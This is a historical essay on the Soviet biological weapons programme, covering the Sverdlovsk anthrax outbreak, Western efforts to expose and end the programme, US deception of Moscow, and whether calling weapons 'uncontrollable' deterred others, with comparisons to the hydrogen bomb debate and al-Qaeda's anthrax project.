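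After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993, and they described their investigation in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. The most useful was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families. The team interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, read the names on the graves, and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man from the autopsy notes, leaving 66 deaths. They also documented 11 survivors.

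The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, and then mapped where each of them had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip.

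Five men who lived and worked in other parts of the city were all reservists who had attended classes that week at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for many hours that day and seldom did so again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later. Livestock died in six villages south of the city on the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from the compound.

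| | Soviet account, 1988 | Meselson and colleagues, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contaminated meat and sick animals | Spores carried by the wind from Compound 19 |
| Patients | 96 | 77 documented |
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| How the dead caught it | By eating | By breathing |

Tainted meat cannot explain why people fell ill in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Together, the map, the weather and the reservists' timetable establish where the spores came from and on what day, but not what the staff were making or what went wrong. One theory is that a filter was faulty or missing, but according to the journalist Judith Miller, the cause is still unclear. Soviet officials had reported the number of deaths almost correctly but lied about what caused them.

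The false story also shaped the city's response. Posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints seized and burned it. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and clinics vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. The army took little or no part. Laboratory tests did not identify anthrax until 11 April, and by the end of that day at least 21 people had died, according to the study's list of cases. If anyone in the compound knew of the leak on 2 April, a warning that day would have given doctors nine more days to find and treat patients.

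The outbreak bears on all four meanings that officials in Washington had given to "uncontrollable". The spores drifted well beyond the edge of the city. They did not cause a contagious epidemic, and the researchers found no sign that any patient had infected another. The effects were hard to predict. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud fell ill, and the researchers could not explain why nobody in the city under the age of 24 is known to have caught the disease by breathing the spores. The agent also harmed its owner's side, as the dead included five residents of Compound 19 and five of the neighbouring base.

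In 1969 Kissinger had asked about the harm that using the weapons in war might do to friendly populations. Sverdlovsk showed a different risk, because people there died from an agent that nobody had used as a weapon. Many more might have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre. The authorities soon shut the production plant but moved its work to a Biopreparat site at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, much as they had moved work elsewhere after the plague deaths of 1937.

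### Defectors, denials and an admission

The US government formally reported to Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. The US had no witness from inside the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its major research institutes, defected to Britain. Leitenberg and most other accounts date the defection to late October, but Zilinskas dates it to March.

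The Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, under the heading "Special Problems". Its papers, which researchers obtained in 2006, contain proposals to destroy the stocks and keep everything else. Destroying the stocks would have removed the most incriminating evidence with little loss of capability, because the standby factories could have replaced them. Leitenberg thinks the destruction began only in late 1989.

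In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Over the next sixteen months, their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister. Gorbachev told President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Secretary of State James Baker that the programme did not exist. The Politburo papers prove that he knew it did. Leitenberg partly explains the denials, without excusing them, by noting that the military habitually lied to the Politburo about the programme and that Gorbachev was losing control of the country.

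Under this pressure, the Soviet Union let a British and American team tour four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The team left convinced that the work there was offensive, though their hosts insisted it was defensive. That December, a Soviet group that included Alibek inspected the former American sites in return. Alibek later wrote that the trip persuaded him that the United States had ended its offensive programme. He resigned from Biopreparat early in 1992 and moved that year to the United States, where he became the government's second source on the Soviet programme, and a more senior one than the first.

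Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted under American pressure in 1992 that there had been an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. He had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "that our military developments were the cause". The chairman of the committee he had created to oversee disarmament soon cast doubt on this.

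Yeltsin promised Washington and London that he would close the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it. He issued a decree in April, but the officers kept their posts. After more defections, the American and British governments concluded that work was still going on in September 1992. That month they obtained a joint statement in which Russia agreed to let visitors into the Defence Ministry's biological sites.

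Russian negotiators then discussed the terms from 1993 to 1996. They wanted matching visits to Western sites, including those of private drug companies, which American and British officials found awkward to arrange. President Bill Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, but according to Leitenberg, Yeltsin had lost interest. The three governments gave up the talks, and the military institutes stayed closed. The process had gone further than the treaty, which provides for no inspections, but it still depended on the consent of the ministry that the visitors wanted to inspect.

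American and European governments paid to convert the institutes of Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry to peaceful work, and this funding gave foreign scientists access to them. Biopreparat, which the Soviet government had created as a cover, became the most open part of the programme, while the Defence Ministry's three main institutes stayed closed to outsiders. Leitenberg is fairly certain that the converted institutes turned to legitimate research and business, and he thinks almost no weapons knowledge leaked to other countries. Analysts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative are more concerned, because Russia has not consolidated some collections of dangerous microbes and other governments might recruit former weapons scientists.

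### The accusations against Russia today

In its April compliance report, the State Department (2025) assesses that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the treaty. It concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes. It adds that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in the annual declarations that treaty members exchange, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. The department also points to expensive renovations, still under way in 2024, at the virus institute near Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad).

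Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their 2012 book, quotes their judgement that the situation was "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". They thought Russia might be keeping parts of an offensive programme, but also that the situation might be better than people feared. In 2014 Leitenberg still saw no way to know what went on in the closed institutes. He was troubled that Vladimir Putin had written in 2012 about developing weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and had never withdrawn or explained the remark.

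The State Department may have secret intelligence that justifies its firmer conclusion, but its published evidence does not. Refurbishing an old virus institute is consistent with either a weapons programme or vaccine research. The secrecy is stronger evidence, because Russia promised access in 1992 and has had three decades to provide it.

A new dispute over Moscow's disclosure practices began in October 2026, after a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia died. The United States warned Russia that withholding details ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Knox (2026) reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* that the department had also officially requested information. Neither account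 includes an allegation of weapons work, and plague occurs naturally in parts of Siberia.

Russian officials reject the American charges. Zilinskas writes that since Putin came to power they have gone back on Yeltsin's admission and say that even the Soviet programme was purely defensive and legal. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's troops for defence against biological weapons, said that newly declassified American documents supported Moscow's accusations of military work at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). His main evidence was a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied the microbes that cause plague, anthrax and other diseases. Public health laboratories routinely study such microbes, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons.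 The building works at Sergiyev Posad do not show that either, but Russia inherited that institute from a weapons programme that its own president admitted, and it has never let foreign inspectors in to see what became of it.

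## Why were Soviet leaders not persuaded?

Soviet leaders enlarged their biological weapons programme mainly because a few ambitious scientists and officers convinced them that new biology would make the weapons much better. The treaty had no inspections, so the programme was also easy to hide. Many people in it believed the Americans had never ended their own. The FBI and the US Army encouraged that belief with false reports for more than a year, but nobody has shown that the reports influenced the decision.

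Soviet leaders had approved the expansion by the end of 1971, so nothing they learned later can have caused it, though later information may have helped to keep the programme going.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | Soviet leaders order preparations to match American chemical and biological weapons |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons; false reports of a secret American programme follow |
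| 1970 or early 1971 | Yuri Ovchinnikov urges the Central Committee to apply new biology to weapons |
| Mid-1971 | American officials stop the false reports |
| By the end of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the larger programme |
| August 1972 | Soviet officials visit Fort Detrick |

Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found the 1967 decree listed in the index to Central Committee files that are still closed. According to Zilinskas, who quotes him, the decree reviewed evidence of an "extensive and successful" American programme. Soviet leaders were therefore responding to a real programme, which Nixon ended two years later.

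### Did Moscow think the renunciation was a trick?

Ken Alibek of Biopreparat said in Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he had "strongly believed" the United States had an offensive programme until he toured its old sites in 1991. He changed his mind because the sites were derelict and he knew Soviet intelligence had no information about any others.

The former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all attended briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. According to Leitenberg's 2013 lecture slides from CISSM, his research centre at the University of Maryland, the officers never offered any evidence.

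In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet minister of health, led a small group of Soviet officials to Fort Detrick, which was becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had hardly begun, so the building looked much as the US Army had left it. Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit, and a reporter for Science wondered whether the Russians still suspected secret weapons work.

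American publications gave suspicious readers more reason for doubt. In 1970 the lead article in a US Army journal for senior officers was a doctor's essay on "ethnic weapons", which would harm some populations and spare others. Zilinskas points out that such an article in a Soviet journal would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers could easily mistake it for American policy. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Americans had long been working on "genetic weapons", citing Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970.

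Leitenberg has offered a simpler reason for the suspicion, which is that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating because they themselves would have cheated. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who attended one of Leitenberg's talks, reports this explanation in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

The most senior Soviet officials may have known that there was no serious American programme. In a passage of his memoir quoted in The New York Review of Books, Alibek concludes that they "must have known all along", because their capable intelligence agencies had found no real evidence of one. He thought they had kept claiming that it existed to give scientists a sense of urgency. Zilinskas also assumes that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence, the GRU, knew the truth. But they did not necessarily pass it on, and the GRU often exaggerated American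 strength in its reports to the General Staff, which used them to get money from the Politburo.

Officials who found no evidence of a secret programme could also have decided that the Americans had hidden it well. One version was that Washington had moved the work to universities and private companies, which visitors could not disprove by touring an old Army site. As late as May 1990, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum on the Soviet programme and added that the United States was doing the same. According to the CISSM slides, Zaikov was one of only four men who knew everything about the Soviet programme. He may have believed his claim about the United States or been giving Gorbachev an excuse.

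There is fairly good evidence that scientists and middle-ranking officers believed the Americans still had biological weapons, but the evidence about Brezhnev and his colleagues in 1971 is poor. By 1991 some of the generals were clearly not looking for the truth. Before Alibek left for the United States, his superior told him to come back with evidence of American weapons whatever he saw. Alibek said another general threatened to dismiss subordinates on the trip if they found none, which he would have had no need to do if he sincerely suspected the Americans.

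### What American agents told Moscow

Garthoff (2000) argued in *Polyakov's Run* that American intelligence had itself encouraged Soviet suspicion. Moscow received false reports that the Americans were secretly continuing their biological programme, some of them through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer spying for the United States.

These reports are easy to confuse with Operation Shocker, a better-known deception about nerve gas. According to the Publishers Weekly review of David Wise's *Cassidy's Run*, Army sergeant Joseph Cassidy began posing as a traitor in 1959 and continued for 21 years. He gave his Soviet handlers a mixture of real and false secrets to sidetrack their chemical weapons programme. According to the CISSM slides, the operation included some documents on botulinum toxin, but the work with Polyakov was a separate effort about biological weapons.

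The FBI and the Army originally used that effort to mislead the Soviet Union about which agents the United States was testing in the Pacific. The Soviets knew about the trials. After November 1969 the FBI and the Army added the claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg writes that other government agencies knew nothing about this. In 1971, while Washington was negotiating with Moscow on nuclear arms, the FBI described the operation to a group of State Department officials, and one of them alerted the National Security Council. The deception ended by the middle of that year.

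Nobody has established whether the agents stopped sending such reports or tried to correct them. Wellerstein doubts that a correction would have worked, since the Soviet officers who received it would have had no more reason to believe it than the original claim.

The dates fit Garthoff's argument, because the false reports went to Moscow while its leaders were considering the expansion. FAS reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 book, called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes a stronger claim, that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. By 2014, however, Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, and in 2016 Zilinskas left it out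 of his list of six factors behind that decision.

Leitenberg reached his conclusion mainly because none of the officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of the false reports, and the available Politburo papers do not mention them. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and few of the people he interviewed would have been allowed to read a spy's reports in 1971. His conclusion is more convincing because Soviet officials were already inclined to suspect the Americans, and Ovchinnikov could argue from published American science without pointing to a secret programme. The FBI and the Army did deceive Moscow about biological weapons, but on present evidence they probably strengthened an existing suspicion rather than creating one.

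### What Soviet planners wanted the weapons for

American officials thought nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant, but Soviet planners may have seen the two as complementary. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the military meant to use biological weapons in several kinds of war, which Zilinskas described in 2016. After a full nuclear exchange, contagious disease could kill many of the surviving Americans and slow the country's recovery. This might have appealed to the General Staff, which thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and would come out of such a war in better condition. In a long war, the Soviet Union could attack livestock and crops. In a more limited war, it could sicken the defenders of ports and airfields and then capture the facilities intact.

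Many of the scientists said that China was the target, usually citing its huge population. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and a Soviet general later recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. But Wellerstein came away from a 2012 talk by Leitenberg with the impression that Soviet planners had apparently not thought of using the weapons against China. In 2014, Leitenberg included China among the likely targets.

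All this is conjecture, because the scientists heard it second-hand from military colleagues. In the early 1990s, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet planners at length about strategy, and the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in either volume of the results. Extreme secrecy may explain the omission, but the planners may also have given the weapons little thought. The Soviet Union also seems to have had no means of reaching American survivors with them. The CISSM slides suggest that this was an arms programme "run amok", because it had so much research and production but such weak means of delivery.

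General Andrian Danilevich told Hines in an interview that chemical weapons were secondary and meant only for retaliation, but that the Soviet Union "could not concede to the U.S. superiority in this field". If the generals thought about biological weapons the same way, doubts about their usefulness would not have been enough to stop the programme. Nixon's renunciation should have removed the need to keep up with the Americans, but only for Soviet leaders who believed it.

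### Who gained from the programme

The best evidence concerns the people who asked for the expansion. In 1970 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about 36, and soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind the West. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that new biotechnology was vital to national defence. Ovchinnikov modelled it on a letter in which a physicist had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the academy. The CISSM slides name three other scientists as its co-authors.

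Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. Several of the scientists he interviewed said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for the researchers he favoured. According to The New York Review of Books, he raised the equivalent of about $100 million for a new institute on the outskirts of Moscow. In 1985, evidently without mentioning weapons, he told Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist, that Brezhnev had personally backed his plan to modernise Soviet biology for medicine and agriculture.

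Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who was defending the existing programme against sceptical colleagues. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told these colleagues that the Americans had lied and moved their work to companies and universities. Brezhnev was unlikely to examine such claims closely. He left military decisions to the Defence Ministry, and Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled in exercises when he had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A small group with one ally in the General Staff and another in the Politburo could therefore get a very large programme approved.

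Nearly all the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed gave Ovchinnikov most of the credit or blame. He died in 1988, before any of them could speak freely, and it may have suited them to blame a dead colleague. But their account fits his career, his new institute and the military's reluctance. According to the CISSM slides, the Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic about the decision and partly carried on with its older methods.

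### A treaty that was easy to break

Zilinskas lists the likelihood of keeping the programme secret among the factors that made it attractive. But weapons that an enemy does not know about cannot deter it. The Soviet Union had once been interested in deterrence. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a biological attack on the aggressor's own soil. His statement embarrassed the Kremlin, which wanted to be seen as having only defences. After 1969 there were no American biological weapons to deter, and a state that had signed the treaty could no longer threaten anyone with its own.

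Some accounts describe Soviet leaders as cynical. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to obtain their credits and technology, while large military programmes continued. The CISSM slides use the phrase "pure cynical deception" to sum up what Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, revealed about the foreign minister and the Defence Ministry. Alibek wrote that Ovchinnikov had persuaded Brezhnev to use the treaty as a screen.

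These accounts explain why the Soviet Union signed the treaty better than why it wanted the weapons, since it had already run an offensive programme for decades before the treaty existed. But the lack of inspections made it less risky for Soviet leaders to approve Ovchinnikov's proposal. They judged the risk correctly, since no insider revealed the programme to the West until 1989.

The documents that could settle the matter are closed. They include the 1967 decree, Ovchinnikov's memorandum, the 1971 decision, the GRU's reports on the United States and any plans for using the weapons. The most important papers available are from the Gorbachev years. Those posted by the National Security Archive show that the defence minister, the foreign minister and Zaikov all knew the programme was being hidden and discussed how to keep it hidden. They are good evidence of how Soviet leaders protected the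 programme, but not of why their predecessors had wanted it.

### Did Soviet planners think the weapons uncontrollable?

Soviet leaders seem to have thought the danger manageable in peacetime and acceptable in war. In Frontline's transcript, an interviewer asks Alibek how anyone could consider smallpox a weapon when an epidemic might come back to harm the attacker's own people. He replies that a country would never use strategic weapons close to its own territory, and that the Soviet Union would use smallpox only in a total war, when nobody would care about several hundred thousand dead Russians.

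Distance is a weak safeguard against smallpox, which Alibek himself said could cause a pandemic. Vaccination was a better one, at least in the early 1970s, when nearly all Soviet citizens had been vaccinated against the disease. People in several neighbouring countries had much less protection, so Zilinskas thinks the Soviet Union would have avoided contagious agents in a war with China. This is his own reasoning, and no Soviet document confirms it.

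Some Soviet planners saw contagion as an advantage. Alibek said that smallpox became one of the most important Soviet weapons after health authorities declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and countries no longer needed to vaccinate against it. Nixon had cited the possibility of global epidemics as a reason to give up biological weapons, but it could make them more attractive to Soviet officials who wanted to kill the survivors of a nuclear war.

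Their response to accidents was consistent with this attitude. After the plague deaths of 1937 and the Sverdlovsk outbreak, they moved the work and continued it. Alibek, who ran the plant at Stepnogorsk that took over from Sverdlovsk, said that pressure on the staff caused one or two accidents a week there, and that managers considered these minor compared with the gain in output. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at the virus institute in Koltsovo, accidentally infected himself with Marburg virus and died. Less than two years later, a weapon based on the virus was ready for the Defence Ministry's approval.

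Alibek is the main source for most of this, and Wellerstein noted Leitenberg's warning that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Some officers may have objected in reports that are still secret. But the programme continued after every accident that outsiders know about, so anyone who thought it too dangerous failed to stop it.

### What a different American message could have changed

Some Soviet generals already doubted that biological weapons were worth the money, and Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have strengthened their case. But describing the weapons as "uncontrollable" did little to help the generals. Ovchinnikov was promising that new biology would overcome the weaknesses of the older weapons, so a complaint about existing weapons could serve as an argument for more research. The American argument that biological weapons were too slow for retaliation was no more useful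 to them, because the uses Soviet scientists described did not depend on a quick response.

Earlier American messages had also suggested that biological weapons were useful. Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American programme during the war, published an article and a book about the weapons in the late 1940s. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The United States then spent two decades building and testing biological weapons. A single speech was unlikely to convince Soviet officers that all this work had been for nothing.

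In PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson, the scientist who had done most to persuade the White House, called it a "myth" that he and others had thought the weapons ineffective. He said they had told Nixon that the weapons could destroy whole countries, so the United States should not develop them for others to copy. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence officer, told PBS that many people in the West nevertheless came to assume that the Russians would not build weapons the Americans had dropped as useless. The idea that the weapons did not work may have reassured Western governments more than it influenced the Soviet one.

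Better proof might have done more than better wording to persuade Soviet leaders. The United States let American and foreign journalists watch it dispose of its stocks. It could also have brought Soviet specialists back to Fort Detrick once the cancer researchers had moved in, and not told Moscow through Polyakov that the renunciation was false. Alibek's reaction in 1991 shows that an informed visitor could be convinced, though his superiors had wanted the opposite finding. More openness in 1970 would probably have helped the sceptical generals, but not enough to defeat Ovchinnikov and Smirnov.

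The American defensive programme would have remained a difficulty in any case. Officials in Washington considered it modest and knew that Kissinger's permission to study "offensive aspects" of the agents had limits. To Soviet leaders, the US Army appeared to be still studying a weapon it had announced it was giving up, with no published limit on the research.

Soviet officials also knew from experience that defence was a useful cover. The CISSM slides describe a system of "legends" at Biopreparat. Outsiders heard that an institute did civilian work, staff with some clearance heard that it was developing defences, and only a small group knew about the weapons. At Koltsovo that group numbered 30 out of 4,200 employees. Officials who ran such a system could easily imagine an American one, and a published budget or a tour would not have reassured them. In 1991, British and American inspectors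 were equally, and correctly, sceptical of Soviet claims about defence.

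## Has calling a weapon uncontrollable stopped others from seeking it?

There is little evidence that calling a weapon uncontrollable has stopped others from seeking it. In 1949 American scientists condemned the hydrogen bomb in stronger language than Nixon later used about biological weapons, and three months later the US government decided to develop it. In 1999 an al-Qaeda leader wrote that American warnings had drawn his attention to biological weapons. Several states started or expanded biological weapons programmes after the 1972 treaty banning them. Most of those programmes have since ended, apparently for reasons that had little to do with such warnings.

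### The hydrogen bomb debate

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, and officials in Washington began to argue about whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed American nuclear weapons, put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. One of the eight, Lee DuBridge, was Nixon's science adviser twenty years later and recommended giving up biological weapons.

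The advisers were struck most by how powerful the bomb could be. Once engineers found a way to ignite it, they could make it more powerful by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The committee saw "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except the difficulty of delivering it, and a ship could carry a bomb far too big for any aircraft. Even a bomb small enough for an aircraft would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and devastate hundreds of square miles. The advisers thought the chance of producing the weapon within five years was better than even.

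They were warning that the bomb's effects would reach far beyond any military target, and perhaps around the world, not that its owner would lose control of it. A president could still decide whether and where to use it. Six members, including Oppenheimer and DuBridge, were alarmed by the radioactivity that a few very large bombs might release. They thought the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

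The committee also considered the objection that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. The six replied that an American programme would not deter them, and that if they used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six wanted an unconditional renunciation, which they hoped would set an example of limits on war. Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other nations to make the same promise. They thought the promise might be worth having even without inspectors, because any country would need a test before it had a working weapon, and the United States could probably detect that test.

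The five commissioners were divided. Their chairman, Lilienthal, reported to Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) that he and two others opposed building the weapon. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls and build the bomb if that failed. Dean wrote that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly".

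The commissioners also told Truman that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs could pollute the earth's atmosphere to a dangerous extent. This was the claim closest to Nixon's later warning about global epidemics. About two weeks later, on 25 November, Strauss (1949) reported in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that new studies put the number at many hundreds. Scientists also underestimated the bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and fallout reached islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. The accident strengthened public demands for a test ban, but neither superpower gave up the weapon.

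Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that the advisers' case contained a "fundamental inconsistency". They said that the hydrogen bomb was uniquely terrible, but also that it would add little to the existing stock of atomic bombs. McMahon asked why they singled it out if it added so little. If it was as destructive as they said, he argued, its military role would seem to be decisive. He estimated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one hydrogen bomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

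A weapon can be very destructive and still add little if its owner can already destroy every target that matters. Officials concluded roughly this about lethal germs in 1969. McMahon noted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, though he could think of many other targets, from oil fields to fleets. But he had seen that the advisers' warning could work against them, because the more destruction they described, the more frightening it became to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one.

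On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defence that sole Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it. Strauss argued that the danger lay "in human behavior" rather than in the weapon's physical nature, and he did not think the Kremlin would believe a renunciation. Soviet officers were suspicious of Nixon's announcement in 1969, which suggests that Strauss was right to worry.

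McMahon agreed with the scientists that the bomb was horrifying. In a letter, he urged Truman to describe it to the United Nations, so that public revulsion would push Moscow towards international control while the United States went on building the bomb. He treated the weapon as both a shared threat and a strategic prize.

Truman had asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson to advise him together. According to an article on the Oxford University Press blog, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation straight to the president, who had made up his mind before the three men met him on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, released that day, Truman (1950) said he had to make sure the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor" and that work would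 continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Formally he had only told the commission to continue its work, but in early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

By April officials were describing the bomb as worth getting first. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, warned that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the risk of an attack or of pressure on the "free world". It said an American lead should allow the United States to put more pressure on Moscow for a time.

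| | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Biological weapons, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Unlimited power, possible global contamination | Uncontrollable effects, possible global epidemics |
| What the United States had | A design problem it would probably solve | Small stocks and a factory |
| The Joint Chiefs | Wanted the weapon | Gave way |
| Fear of a Soviet monopoly | Widespread | Raised by General Wheeler, without support |
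| Decision | Go ahead | Renounce |

The advisers' warning in 1949 was at least as alarming as Nixon's, so the strength of the warning cannot explain why the decisions differed. The military's attitude and the fear of a Soviet monopoly explain the difference much better. The outcome does not mean that the advisers were wrong. After the government declassified their report, the physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that their opposition had been basically correct.

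Because the advisers wrote in secret, they could persuade only American officials. Soviet physicists had begun working on a hydrogen bomb in 1948 and tested their first thermonuclear design in 1953. Nobody can say whether an American renunciation would have made them stop.

### A memo on an al-Qaeda computer

In the 1990s American officials often gave the public a different warning, that terrorists could easily make biological weapons, and at least one terrorist leader noticed it.

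The evidence comes from a computer used mainly by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Someone stole it from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell in 2001, and the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison later bought it, according to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarises his article in The Atlantic. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes a message that al-Zawahiri sent to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, on 15 April 1999.

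The memo's provenance is weak because it begins with a thief's account. But searchers at sites near Kandahar later found letters to al-Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist, and these fit the memo's description of a programme that was just beginning.

Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He called the weapons extremely dangerous, but admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials. The talk of how easy they were to make had attracted him, and in the passages that Pita and Gunaratna quote, he does not mention any risk of losing control of them.

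He also saw an advantage in the fact that an attack might go undetected for days, which would increase the number of victims. In 1969 the same delay had helped persuade Nixon's advisers that biological weapons were useless for retaliation, but al-Qaeda intended to strike first. The works he wanted Atif to obtain included *Peace or Pestilence*, in which Theodor Rosebury had tried to explain how the world could avoid biological warfare. Some former Soviet weapons scientists also remembered Rosebury's publications as a reason for their country's interest in biological weapons.

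Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have come from William Cohen, the American secretary of defence. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Searchers in Afghanistan reportedly found a photograph of him holding the bag.

Al-Qaeda's interest has other explanations. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, traced it to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) attributes it to a long-standing ambition that al-Qaeda's leaders considered a religious obligation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, members at first thought such weapons would serve as a deterrent. In 1998, a year before the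 memo, bin Laden declared it a duty to acquire weapons of mass destruction, so American warnings did not create the ambition, though they may have turned it towards biological weapons. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, which gave him a reason to emphasize the enemy's fear.

The project, which began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, achieved little. According to Pita and Gunaratna, the Pakistani microbiologist failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced the group to abandon the laboratory.

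Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, took the project more seriously. In a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, he called it sophisticated and thought al-Qaeda meant it for an attack as deadly as a nuclear bomb. The Deccan Herald reports that he believed the group had obtained dangerous strains before September 2001. But he too thought it had apparently failed to turn them into a weapon.

### Britain, Iraq and South Africa

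Governments have more reason than terrorists to fear a weapon that might spread, because they have their own populations to protect. But the British, Iraqi and South African governments seem to have been thinking mainly about other things.

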